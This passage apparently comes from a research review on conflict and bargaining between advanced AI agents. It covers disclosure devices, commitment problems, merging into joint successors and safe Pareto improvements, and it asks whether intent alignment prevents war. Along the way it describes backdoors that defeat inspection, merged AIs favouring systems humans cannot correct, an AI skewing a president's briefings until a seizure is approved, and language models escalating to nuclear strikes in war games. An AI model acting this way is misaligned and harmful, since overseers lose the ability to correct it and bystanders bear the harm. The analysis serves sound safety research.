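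In the example, the devices could give A 0.4 if B turns out to be strong and 0.8 if B turns out to be weak. A then gets 0.7 on average instead of 0.675. A strong B gets 0.6 instead of 0.5, a weak B still gets 0.2, and the agents never fight. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices always allow an efficient equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies that wastes nothing and in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy.

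AI systems might do something similar by making copies of themselves. Clifton suggests that the copies could inspect each other and send back only the information needed for a bargain. Allan Dafoe, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described a version of this to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Two AI delegates would bargain inside a sealed box, and only their proposed deal, or a report that they had found none, could leave it.

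All of these schemes depend on verifying what an agent reveals. Dafoe pointed out that an AI could contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that completely changes its behaviour. An inspector who could read every part of its neural network might still miss the trigger and so misjudge the AI. There may also be no short description of how willing an agent is to fight. Clifton imagines far-future AI civilisations so complex that others could learn this only by running resource-intensive simulations of what they would do.

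The devices make an efficient equilibrium possible, but they also allow many wasteful equilibria, and the proof does not show that agents will choose an efficient one. DiGiovanni and Clifton present their result as an upper limit on how well agents could cooperate, and note that current systems lack the abilities it requires.

### Commitment inability

Agents with no secrets may still fight if they can't trust each other to keep a deal, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A shift in power can create the same problem. Suppose A and B both want a resource worth 1. A would win a fight today with probability 0.6, but B is growing stronger, and in a year A's chance will be only 0.3. A fight would settle the dispute for good, but each agent would lose 0.1 by fighting. Today, both would prefer any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to fighting. But B can reopen the dispute in a year, when it would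 rather fight than let A keep more than 0.4. A therefore does better by attacking now, which gives it an expected 0.5.

If nearly all the benefit of the prize lies in the future, and B can't give A anything today that B couldn't later take back, A is sure to attack when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than cA + cB, the width of the bargaining range. Agents that lose little by fighting will therefore fight over small shifts in power. If each loses only 0.01 of the prize's value by fighting, a fall of 3 percentage points is enough to make A attack.

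Clifton calls this a preemptive attack, but political scientists usually call it preventive. They use "preemptive" for an attack meant to gain the advantage of striking first. That advantage can also make peace impossible to keep. Suppose two equally strong agents would each lose 0.1 by fighting, but whichever strikes first wins with probability 0.65. Striking first is then worth 0.55. No division gives both agents that much, so at least one of them always does better by striking first, even though both would prefer an equal split to a war they start at the same moment.

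B could prevent the attack by binding itself not to grow stronger, or to compensate A if it does. Such promises may be believable between programs that can read each other's code. In a computer version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and betrays otherwise. Both programs then cooperate, and neither player can gain by changing its program, because the other program would then betray it. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea of conditional commitments back at least to the economist Thomas Schelling in 1956.

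This solution is fragile, since two programs that differ by a single character would betray each other even if their authors intended the same thing. Oesterheld has designed programs that avoid this by responding to what the other program does rather than to its exact code.

AI systems might go further and merge their goals. Wei Dai, a writer on AI risk, has argued that two systems could build a joint successor to pursue a compromise between their goals, then hand it their resources. Clifton calls this a "value handshake". In the example of the growing rival, B would then have no separate power to use to reopen the deal. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the most compelling version he had heard came from the researcher Carl Shulman, in which the two AIs build a third from the ground up and each checks that the third has no backdoor or secret bias before giving it power.

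If uA and uB are the two agents' utilities, the successor could maximise

λuA + (1 − λ)uB

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on A's goals. It would never choose a wasteful outcome, because anything better for both agents would increase the sum. But it might not share the prize. If both agents value each unit of the prize equally, the successor gives all of it to whichever agent has the larger weight. The agents could avoid this by building a successor that carries out a treaty with fixed shares.

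A common objection is that AI systems may have no explicit utility function to merge. Any goals a neural network has may be spread throughout it and mixed up with everything else it does. Supporters of merging reply that the AIs could find and combine the parts of their networks that evaluate outcomes, without writing their goals down. They add that AIs with more separable goals could outcompete those that can't do this by cooperating better. That may be true in the long run, but nobody has shown that goals in a highly capable system will be separable. The agents would also have to agree on λ, which is another bargaining problem.

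### Miscoordination

Two agents that know each other's strength and can make binding commitments may still choose incompatible ones. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a 2026 plan for work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni imagines two AIs that can each build a successor bound to demand 60% of a contested resource. If it takes time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out.

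An agent may knowingly take this risk. Suppose it can either lock in a demand for 60% or stay flexible, in which case it gets 50% against a flexible agent and 40% against one that has locked in. If both lock in, they fight, and each expects to be left with f. An agent that thinks the other will stay flexible with probability q expects 0.6q + f(1 − q) from locking in and 0.5q + 0.4(1 − q) from staying flexible. For f below 0.4, it prefers to lock in if

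q > (0.4 − f)/(0.5 − f).

| What a fight leaves each agent (f) | How sure an agent must be that the other will stay flexible |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 67% |
| 0 | 80% |
| −1 | 93% |

Agents are more cautious when a fight would be more destructive, but they may still fight. Even if fighting would leave them both with nothing, two agents that are each 85% sure the other will stay flexible will both lock in their demands.

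More credible commitments can make this worse. If neither agent could lock in a demand for 60%, the two might settle on an equal split. The ability to lock in a demand gives each a chance of getting more and so creates the risk of a fight. Clifton adds that small improvements in credibility could also encourage agents to make more threats, and that the resulting losses could outweigh the benefits of more reliable promises.

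An agent could commit to demanding 60% but promise to back down if the other agent has made an incompatible demand. However, DiGiovanni explains that if others know the agent will back down, they can exploit it by demanding more, so it may prefer a commitment without exceptions.

Even programs that can read each other may fail to coordinate. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting. Each principal values its favourite time at 3, the other's favourite at 1, a third time at 1 and no meeting at 0. Each assistant submits a program that either insists on its principal's favourite time or gives way to a program that insists.

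An assistant can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 by always accepting the other's favourite time. If it insists on its own, it gets 3 when the other gives way and 0 when the other also insists. So it expects to do better by insisting if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to give way. If both assistants think this, both insist and the meeting doesn't happen. Reading the other's program doesn't help, because each assistant has to submit its own program before it sees the other's.

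### Whether the list is complete

Clifton argues that, apart from a few implausible cases, these three causes explain every wasteful outcome between rational agents. He considers agents that are in equilibrium separately from those that aren't. Agents are in equilibrium when each correctly expects the other's strategy and responds to it as well as it can.

For agents that are in equilibrium and have no secrets, he relies on a theorem that Kalai and colleagues published in 2010. If agents can make conditional commitments and draw lots together, any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone can be an equilibrium. So if every equilibrium is wasteful, the agents must be unable to make such commitments, or unable to draw lots for a prize they can't divide. Secrets lead to waste only when the agents can't or won't disclose them.

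Agents may also settle into a bad equilibrium when a better one is available. For example, two hunters could catch a stag together, but each hunts hares because each correctly expects the other to hunt hares.

Agents that aren't in equilibrium have misjudged each other. If both are trying to reach some efficient outcome, they have miscoordinated. The only other possibility, according to Clifton, is that an agent refuses to cooperate because it fears meeting another agent that punishes cooperators more harshly than defectors.

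Clifton calls the argument informal. The theorem covers only agents without private information, and he doesn't estimate how rare the remaining cases are. He also assumes that agents maximise expected utility, so his list of causes leaves out errors of reasoning. The causes also overlap. According to Dafoe's summary, Powell argued that nearly every failure to cooperate is a commitment problem, because agents that could bind themselves to obey a fair judge could resolve any dispute.

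Clifton dismisses bad equilibria as unlikely, but Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, consider them a central danger. They argue that introducing a powerful AI can push a society from one stable pattern of behaviour into a worse one, which habits and shared infrastructure can then make hard to escape. Everyone may fully understand the situation and still be unable to improve it alone.

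### The case for highly cooperative AI

Optimists think that AI systems will become very good at overcoming all these obstacles. An agent that can't cooperate is bad at many jobs, so developers have a commercial reason to make agents better at cooperating. AI systems can exchange far more information than human negotiators can. People can test a copy of a system in thousands of situations to see whether it keeps its promises, then expect identical copies to behave the same way. Developers can also try many more kinds of mind than evolution has produced, and some are likely to cooperate better than humans do.

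People have learned to cooperate in larger and larger groups, which gives this view some support. Dafoe's "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" is that the ability to cooperate grows with general capability until AGIs can solve even global coordination problems. If so, people can concentrate on making AGI safe and leave these problems to it. Dafoe named the hypothesis but doesn't endorse it. He told 80,000 Hours that Shulman and the AI researcher Paul Christiano had made the case for it.

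Dafoe also gave reasons for doubt. People have similar bodies, upbringings and desires, which helps them predict each other, and rival democracies can read each other's newspapers. AI systems might have much stranger goals, and a bargainer has little reason to let its opponent inspect its neural network. The friendliness of today's chatbots is weak evidence that AI systems will reach agreements, because being nice is different from being skilled at negotiating. People who send an AI to negotiate will want it to represent their interests faithfully, even if that makes it less nice to the other side.

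Clifton suggests that early AGIs might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect each other or design trustworthy successors. At that stage, they would be little better than humans at solving problems of information and commitment.

Even agents that could build such tools might not take the time if a rival would gain a decisive lead in the meantime. In the example of the weak point, conditional disclosure increased A's average payoff by 0.025 of the prize. If developing the tools would lower A's average payoff by more than that, A would rather accept a 25% risk of a fight. This problem may pass as AI matures, but an early conflict could do lasting damage.

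People may be able to influence which abilities AI develops first. Dafoe favours developing cooperative skill early, so that AI can help societies cope with rapid change. Others, including Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, are wary of this, since an AI that excels at materials science but is poor at strategy may be easier for people to control.

Trivedi and colleagues question whether the ability to cooperate grows with capability. They define cooperation as the process by which many parties, adapting to one another, reach good equilibria and avoid bad ones. They call the usual way of building AI solipsistic because it treats the world as something that doesn't react to the AI. Developers train a system on past data and test it on fixed tasks, but once they release it, people, institutions and other AI systems change their behaviour in response.

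In their example, set in San Francisco in 2027, competing AI systems make false restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and prices rise with the apparent demand. By the end of the evening, fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get a meal, although each system has done what its designers asked.

Trivedi and colleagues doubt that even a superintelligent AI could predict these reactions. They argue that its release would create situations with no precedent in its data, that others would change their behaviour again once they knew it was predicting them, and that there would be too many possible combinations to model. They also don't expect competition to eliminate uncooperative systems. Competition rewards cooperation when the same identifiable parties meet repeatedly, but developers can retrain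 an AI or release it under another name.

The paper offers an argument rather than experimental results, and it concerns how developers train AI more than the limits of what AI can do. Part of its criticism would not apply to a system that trained among other adapting agents or kept learning after release. Its evidence is also mixed. The pricing algorithms it cites learn to collude, which is successful cooperation. The restaurant example is a better case of AI systems failing to cooperate, because they waste tables that their own users wanted. The paper gives good reason to doubt that capable AI will automatically serve society well, but weaker reason to expect AI systems to fight each other.

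### Safe Pareto improvements

If agents can't be sure of reaching a deal, they may still be able to make failure less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer proposed the idea. In the version that DiGiovanni and colleagues use, a rule f replaces the agents' original programs p with new ones, f(p), such that

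U(f(p)) ≥ U(p)

for every agent and every possible p, and at least one agent does strictly better for some p. Here U(p) is an agent's payoff when all the agents use the programs p.

One such change is to replace a real war with a simulated one. Suppose two equally strong agents both demand 60%, and a fight would leave each with 0.2. If they have agreed in advance to settle clashing demands by simulating a war and accepting the result, nothing is destroyed and each expects 0.5. Neither has to reduce its demand, and they don't have to agree on what would be fair.

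A surrogate goal protects an agent against threats. Suppose B can threaten to destroy a power station that A needs. A gives its successor an additional goal, such as preventing anyone from simulating clouds (Clifton's example). The successor gives in to a threat to simulate clouds just as often as it would have to a threat against the power station, even if the cloud threat is slightly easier for B to carry out. B then prefers to make the cloud threat. If bargaining fails and B carries it out, the power station survives.

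DiGiovanni and colleagues also describe programs that renegotiate. Each program computes what would happen if both agents followed their original strategies. If the result would be wasteful, the program proposes an outcome that is better for both agents. If both programs propose the same outcome, they adopt it. In the scheduling example, two assistants that insist on different times could fall back on the third time, which gives each principal 1 instead of 0.

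Each agent still has to want to take part in the simulation. An agent that expects a failed negotiation to end in a simulated war has less reason to be cautious. In the earlier formula, if f rises from 0.2 to 0.5, an agent does better by locking in a demand for 60% than by staying flexible, whatever the other agent does. The higher demand does no harm if the other agent also accepts the simulation, but it can lead to a real fight if the other agent refuses.

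For this reason, an agent may join only if the other doesn't increase its demands in response. DiGiovanni considers two versions of this condition. In the first, an agent demands the same as it would have if its counterpart had not joined. In the second, it demands the same as it would have if it had known beforehand that its counterpart would not join. For example, an agent that demands 60% whether or not its counterpart joins, but would have demanded only 50% had it known its counterpart would refuse, meets the first condition but not the second. Researchers haven't settled which condition is necessary.

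The agents may also prefer different improvements and fail to agree on one. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, each agent is still willing to accept a fallback that guarantees it at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. In the scheduling example, that payoff is 1 for each principal.

The guarantee is weaker when agents are dividing a prize. An agent's worst efficient outcome is getting 0 while the other gets everything. A fight in which each expects 0.2 is better than that, so the guarantee doesn't prevent it. The guarantee matters when war would be worse for both sides than complete surrender. Such wars are the most destructive for the agents, but not necessarily for humans.

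The assumptions are demanding. Agents must choose their programs independently and be able to read each other's code exactly. They must also be able to verify how a program would have responded to programs they didn't submit, and believe that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni notes that one of the published algorithms needs repair because it offers its fallback unconditionally, so others lose little by bargaining harder. A fix seems straightforward to him, but he hasn't confirmed that it works.

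DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but isn't overwhelmingly confident that they will. A system could rule them out by making a crude commitment too early. Its developers could also rule them out by accident, for example with a sensible-sounding rule that forbids the AI to change its values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans.

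Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making other bargaining commitments. If an agent sets its demands first, knowing that any threats will target its successor's surrogate goal, it has a reason to demand too much.

### Whether these remedies also protect people

Disclosure can protect people by preventing a fight. But the agreement that makes it safe for an agent to reveal its secrets needs to protect only the agents. A can promise not to attack B's weak point and still attack a city. People may also find it hard to join such agreements, because they can't copy their minds for an AI to inspect. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that AI systems might cooperate so much better with each other than with people that they leave people out.

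Merging would end the agents' conflict, but the successor would care about people only if at least one of the original agents did. Suppose A gives human losses a weight of 0.1 and B ignores them. If the successor gives A's and B's goals equal weight, it will give human losses a weight of 0.05, half as much as A did. People might still benefit, because the successor would also control B's resources, which B would have used without regard for people.

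Wei Dai has pointed out another problem with merging. An AI that people can correct or switch off can't promise that its successor will keep to a compromise. Other AIs may therefore prefer to merge with systems that humans can't control, which would put the more controllable systems at a disadvantage.

Simulated war could spare people almost all the harm of a real one, but other improvements for the agents may protect people less. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, one side demands 50% of the influence over a future AI's values, and the other demands 80% and threatens to trigger a doomsday device. Their fallback is for both to attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. People would be much safer than if the device went off, but they could still be caught in a violent struggle for power. A surrogate goal also protects people only if carrying out the new threat harms nobody. By definition,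 the new threat must be harmless to the target's original goal, but that goal may not include human welfare.

Agents will also invest in these tools only as much as the tools are worth to them. In the weak-point example, conditional disclosure removes a 25% risk of a fight that would cost the two agents a total of 0.2 of the prize, so it saves them 0.05 on average. If the same fight would cost people as much as the whole prize, disclosure saves people 0.25 on average. People would then have good reason to spend 0.10 to develop it, but the agents wouldn't.

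## Whether AI that does what its overseers want would avoid such conflict

Agents that count only their own losses will do too little, by human standards, to prevent fights. One remedy is to make them care about what people care about. An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its overseers want. If the overseers want to avoid a war, such a system will try to avoid it for their sake, so its weight on human losses would in effect be 1. The agents would then count harm to humans from conflict as their own loss, and nobody would need to study AI conflict as a separate problem.

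*When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?*, the third post in the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2022 sequence, accepts that alignment would deal with many causes of conflict. If an AI becomes hostile in training when its developers didn't want it to, it is misaligned, and looking for that hostility inside the model is ordinary alignment research.

But intent alignment describes what an AI tries to do, and the AI may fail. To avoid a war that its overseers don't want, it has to understand their wishes and be able to reach agreements with other agents. The overseers have to be able to correct it when it goes wrong, and they have to care about everyone the war would harm.

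### Conflict that no principal would endorse

The Center on Long-Term Risk calls a conflict unendorsed if it results from a series of AI decisions that none of the AIs' human principals would endorse after appropriate reflection. The third post adds that the test is whether the principal would have endorsed the conflict, on reflection, when the AI was deployed.

Asking the principal at the time of the conflict whether they approve could give the wrong answer. The AI may have influenced the principal for years, so that they now approve of a war they would once have found monstrous. Or the AI may have made an early decision that left war as the least bad option, so that the principal approves of fighting but would never have approved of that decision.

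The two versions of the definition differ when principals disagree. If one government wants a war and the other opposes it, the first version doesn't count the war as unendorsed, because somebody endorses it. The third post defines the term for a single principal and its agent, so the same war can be endorsed on one side and unendorsed on the other. This second version is more useful for identifying whose AI went wrong.

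Nobody has a good account of what people would endorse on reflection. The Center admits in a footnote that its definition is vague, and tries to discuss only behaviour that people would obviously reject on reflection. Giving a better account is difficult partly because people disagree with themselves. According to *The self-unalignment problem*, proposals for aligning AI usually neglect this, and sometimes assume that an aligned AI will know how to handle a person's inner conflicts.

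Suppose a president regards a war as a loss of 10% of the disputed prize when thinking about dead soldiers, but as a gain of 5% when thinking about national honour. If each side were equally likely to win, an AI acting on the first judgement would accept an equal split, while an AI acting on the second would hold out for 55%. On reflection, the president might settle on either judgement, perhaps depending on which one they considered first.

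This vagueness matters little in the most serious cases, because hardly any form of reflection would lead a president to endorse the ruin of the country. It matters more when deciding how much risk of war to accept for a larger share of what is in dispute, and every fight in Fearon's final-demand problem begins with such a choice.

### How a faithful AI could still start a war

The third post argues that unendorsed conflict between intent-aligned systems requires two things to go wrong. The systems must lack some ability to cooperate or have misunderstood what their overseers want in dealings with others, and consulting the overseers must fail to prevent the conflict.

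AI systems that follow their orders could still be unable to cooperate. Suppose two states dispute a stretch of sea, and each has an AI system in charge of its navy. Both governents want peace. One state is growing stronger, and the other would be satisfied with a promise not to reopen the dispute later. But the stronger state's developers chose a design that outsiders can't inspect, so its AI can't prove that it will keep the promise. The other state's AI asks its government for permission to attack now, and the government agrees because waiting looks worse. Both AIs understood their orders, but the developers had made the mistake of choosing a design that made trust impossible. The Center on Long-Term Risk includes cases where such designs get locked in among its scenarios.

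Intent alignment makes war less likely in the earlier example of a growing rival. A attacked because its chance of winning was about to fall by 0.3, while the two agents' combined losses from fighting were only 0.2 of the prize. If each state's people would also lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize, and each AI counted its own people's loss in full, the combined losses would be 0.4 and A would no longer gain by attacking. A faster shift in power could still lead to war.

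An AI might also misread its overseers. Suppose a government has said for years, to impress its rival, that it would gladly fight for a certain port. Its AI takes this literally and concludes that a war would cost the government nothing, when the true cost is 0.1. In the final-demand problem, the AI then asks for 0.60 of the prize instead of 0.55, and the risk of a fight rises from 25% to 50%. The government's average payoff falls only from 0.5125 to 0.50, so overseers who judged the AI by its average results would hardly notice the error.

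The third post separates preferences about outcomes, such as how bad a given conflict would be, from preferences about how to think through a hard bargaining problem. Misunderstandings about the second kind may be harder to correct, because overseers may never have considered how an AI should think through such a problem. The post suggests that overseers might want to forbid some lines of thought, including reasoning about distant superintelligences. An AI that tried to guess what those superintelligences would do might commit itself to a demand for reasons that no overseer could check.

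### When asking the overseers doesn't help

An intent-aligned AI should want to know when it has misunderstood something, so it should ask before doing anything irreversible. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its AI models, already tells them to minimise expected irreversible costs when a user's goals are unclear. Before a long task, the model and the user should agree on what the model may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop for approval. The model may not hack or acquire resources without explicit authorisation.

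Consulting overseers can prevent a lot of harm. If an AI goes wrong in one serious dispute out of ten, and its overseers catch nine of every ten mistakes, only 1% of disputes lead to unendorsed conflict. But an AI may be most likely to go wrong when it can't ask anyone. If half of its mistakes happen in those disputes, and overseers still catch nine in ten of the rest, the figure rises to 5.5%.

An AI may be unable to consult its overseers because they are dead or out of reach. Suppose a government has publicly threatened massive retaliation for any attack, hoping never to carry it out, and has told its defence AI to ask before retaliating. An attack then destroys the capital, and the AI gets no answer. It has to guess what the government would have wanted. The public threats are its best evidence, so it retaliates, although the government had privately decided not to.

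OpenAI's rules require every agreed task to include a time limit, in case people stop responding. When the limit expires, the model stops until somebody confirms a new one. This works well for an AI that books hotels, but a rival who knows that a defence AI will stop when it loses contact has a reason to cut the connection. A government may therefore authorise its AI in advance to act on its own.

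Speed gives governments another reason to do so. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that AI systems would act on their users' conflicting intentions far too quickly for people to resolve the conflicts. Governments could order their systems to wait for approval, but each would be tempted to drop the order. Suppose two equally strong states each expect to get half of a prize if both their systems wait. If only one system waits, its state loses 15% of the prize to the other. Each system that doesn't wait adds 10 percentage points to the risk of an accidental war, in which each state would lose the equivalent of 30% of the prize.

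If only one state drops the approval requirement, it expects 0.65 − 0.03 = 0.62, while the other expects 0.32. If both drop it, each expects 0.44, so the governments are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Better AI could make accidents rarer, but a perfectly obedient AI would stop asking for approval as soon as its government told it to.

Consultation can also fail, even when it happens in time, because the AI has corrupted the overseers' judgement. Suppose a president relies on an AI for daily briefings and rates the alarming ones as the most useful. The AI learns to interpret every move by a rival state in the most threatening way. It does this because the president seems to want it, not because it plans to deceive. After two years of these briefings, the AI asks whether to seize a strait before the rival does, and the president says yes.

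Judging the decision by the president's views at deployment reveals the problem, because the president would have rejected the seizure then. But this test shouldn't rule out honest learning, since the rival may really have become more dangerous. The right comparison is with what the president would have decided at the start if shown the same events fairly, which requires somebody to say what a fair account would have been.

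### Whose losses a faithful AI counts

The objection treats an AI's overseers as if they were all of humanity. *AI 202X* quotes a fictional scenario in which a committee rewriting an AI's rules asks whether "everyone" means all humans or just Americans. Hammond and colleagues point out that aligning agents with different actors isn't enough to prevent conflict if the actors' interests diverge.

Suppose two states dispute a shipping route, and each has an AI that serves it faithfully. State A's AI makes the final demand, and A would have an even chance of winning a war. The fighting would do state B harm equal to between zero and 0.2 of the route's value, and A's AI has no more precise estimate. The fighting would also do A's people harm equal to 0.1 of the route's value. Third countries, which neither AI serves, would suffer harm equal to twice the route's value, through lost trade and hunger.

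| Whose losses A's AI counts | A's cost of war | A's demand | Risk of war | Third countries' average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's ruling circle | 0.04 | 0.58 | 40% | 0.80 |
| All of A's people | 0.10 | 0.55 | 25% | 0.50 |
| All of A's people, plus a twentieth of third countries' losses | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0% | 0 |

An AI that serves all of A's people is less dangerous than one that serves only A's rulers, who escape most of the harm. But when A risks a war, third countries still lose, on average, 40 times as much as A gains. The two AI systems together take into account at most 0.3 of the 2.3 that people would lose in a war.

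Neither government would necessarily regret its decision on reflection. A's government took a gamble that benefits it on average, and if war comes, B's government preferred war to A's terms. Both governments would then have endorsed the war, even though both states would have preferred a compromise and third countries suffer most. "Costly by human lights" has to include the third countries' losses, so it covers many conflicts that the principals endorse.

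The sequence deliberately leaves out problems that are purely about human motives, such as overseers who order a clearly unjustified attack. That is a sensible limit for research on how to build AI, since a faithful AI would make a government that wants conquest more dangerous. But a war like the one over the shipping route is a mixed case. A's government doesn't want the war, and would welcome a tool that let B prove how much it had to lose. Technical work on disclosure could therefore prevent some wars that both principals would have endorsed, a benefit that is easy to miss when the focus is on unendorsed conflict.

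Some writers expect many rival overseers to have AI that does what they want. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that systems able to improve themselves may multiply until a disaster occurs, and that one country's attempt to stop the others could escalate to nuclear war. *The polarity problem* suggests that, with many powerful systems, humanity might survive even if only a critical mass of them were aligned, and could gain influence by joining coalitions. But it also warns that people could become civilian casualties of a long war between AI systems, even if many of them were aligned.

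### What developers tell agents to do for outsiders

Developers don't ask their models to serve a principal, meaning someone the model acts for, regardless of the effects on others. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, aims for Claude to help both its principals and society, and to consider the interests of people who aren't its principals. In one example, Claude negotiates for one person with another AI agent, possibly another copy of Claude, that represents someone else. Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side "but without representing their interests in the negotiation".

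In the model, this means Claude gives outsiders' losses a weight above zero, but Anthropic doesn't say how large. A weight of one twentieth would prevent the war over the shipping route. With a weight of one hundredth, A's cost of war would be 0.12 and the risk of war would still be 20%.

OpenAI protects non-users mostly by limiting what its models may do. The models should disturb them as little as possible and must never help with war crimes or terrorism. But the models must not adopt goals of their own, and should never act directly to benefit humanity unless told to. These limits are clearest when the harmful act is itself forbidden. Demanding 55% of a shipping route is neither violent nor illegal, though it may carry a 25% risk of war. An AI would have to treat that risk as a side effect and weigh it against its principal's interests, and the rules don't specify how much weight to give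 each.

One good reason for this restraint is that a model acting on its own idea of humanity's interests could do great damage if that idea were wrong, and its principals couldn't predict what it would do. Both companies warn that their models don't always behave as intended, and Anthropic has specialised models that the constitution doesn't fully fit. A government might not want its military AI to follow the same rules as a public chatbot.

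The law has long had rules about the loyalty of people who act for others and about outsiders who deal with them. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, argue that computer scientists have paid too little attention to both subjects. If an AI agent had clear, enforceable duties to outsiders, third countries' losses would matter to it even if its principal didn't care about them.

No single developer or government can do that for everyone. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, distinguish settings by how much governance the agents share. One organisation can control all its own agents. Several organisations can agree on rules for a shared platform, though their incentives may clash. The open internet has no central authority, and some failures there are beyond any one organisation's controls.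 Rival states are in a similar position. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) even denies that agents form a society if each serves its own user and they have no shared way to settle disputes.

*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* concludes that only democratic procedures can settle conflicts between the users of AI systems, because no AI has everyone's consent to do it. That seems too strong for disputes between two parties, since the mediator who kept the peace in the earlier model could be an AI and would need only those two parties' consent. But because it would not need the consent of third countries, they would again depend on somebody else to protect them.

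### Whether the work can wait

Even if aligned AI systems could get into conflict by mistake, it might be better to leave the problem to them. Highly capable, aligned assistants could probably do technical research much faster than people can now. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers this an important objection and partly accepts it. It recommends putting off questions that can wait and working now on how to use aligned assistants to reduce the risk of conflict.

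Whether a question can wait depends on when someone needs the answer. If AI assistants work ten times as fast as people, they can do ten years of research in one. Waiting for them is harmless unless an AI has to make an irreversible decision before that year is over. The main worry is early commitments that rule out later remedies, and the Center gives priority to keeping aligned systems from making them. It also wants to protect the discussions in which overseers decide, with an AI's help, how to bargain. This research could produce a manual for overseers on how to train their systems to avoid failures of cooperation.

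The assistants learned from human judgements, so they may also have learned to give bad advice that sounds sensible if the people who rated it knew little about bargaining between AI systems. More research by the same assistants would not reliably expose the error.

Alignment may also fail before AI can contribute much to the research, and the Center notes that people would then have to manage without aligned assistants. Research on training that doesn't favour spite or inflexible commitments might help whether or not alignment succeeds. By contrast, many questions about ideal bargaining between very advanced systems can probably wait.

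Waiting is riskier if the assistants serve rival governments. A government could ask its assistant for a better way to disclose its own strength, or for a threat that its rival can't ignore. A faithful assistant might work equally hard on either, so faster research would not necessarily produce the disclosure method before the threat.

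## What experiments with present AI agents show

Two AI agents may fight in an experiment for different reasons. Both may have preferred a deal that they failed to reach, or one may have preferred fighting to any deal the other could offer. In either case, they may also have ignored harm to people that would have stopped a more considerate agent. The fight alone doesn't show which of these explanations apply, so a useful experiment has to distinguish them.

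### A test that could separate the explanations

A researcher could offer agent A a share of a prize and let it choose between accepting the offer and fighting B for the whole prize. The researcher would tell A its chance of winning, p, and how much a fight would cost A, B and any bystanders, then vary the offer to find the smallest share A accepts. Suppose A values its own holdings minus *a* times B's, as in the spite model, and gives human losses a weight w. Combining the earlier formulas gives

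smallest acceptable share = p − (cA − a × cB + w × h)/(1 + a).

Changing one loss at a time then shows how much weight A gives each one. The table starts with even odds, a loss of 0.1 for each agent, and no human losses.

| Agent A | Smallest share at the start | A's own cost rises to 0.2 | B's cost rises to 0.3 | People would lose 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
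| Enjoys fighting (a gain of 0.15) | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Spiteful (a = 1) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Gives people a weight of 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

All four agents settle for less when fighting would cost them more. Only the spiteful agent holds out for more when B would suffer more, and only the last agent settles for less to protect people. The agent that enjoys fighting responds to changes just as the self-interested one does, but always wants a larger share.

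The researcher has to fix the offers because open bargaining would make these differences hard to detect. If A could choose its own demand, even a self-interested A would demand more when B had more to lose.

In a second stage, two agents whose limits the researcher already knows would bargain freely. If A would accept anything above 0.4 and B would let A have up to 0.6, but they still fight, they have missed a deal that both preferred to fighting. The researcher could then remove one obstacle at a time, by revealing both agents' costs, letting them sign a binding contract, or letting them replace the fight with a simulated one (a safe Pareto improvement). If the fights stop once both agents know each other's costs, private information was probably the cause.

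None of the experiments described here varied all three losses in this way. Most changed the model, the scenario or the wording.

### Nuclear crises between language models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) put five language models in simulated conflicts between nations. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) changed the board game Diplomacy so that players gained from looking after their own populations as well as from conquest. Peace could therefore benefit every player, unlike in the original game.

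The most widely reported war game since then is Project Kahn, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions. The actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the other side's capital and cities, and didn't have to match the announcement.

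At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, aimed at military targets, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side made a strategic threat, such as targeting the other's major cities and demanding surrender. The paper's 95% figure covers actual strikes, although King's College London, where Payne works, described it as the share of scenarios in which models threatened nuclear strikes. The next table gives the results for each model's 14 games.

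| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Made a strategic threat | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

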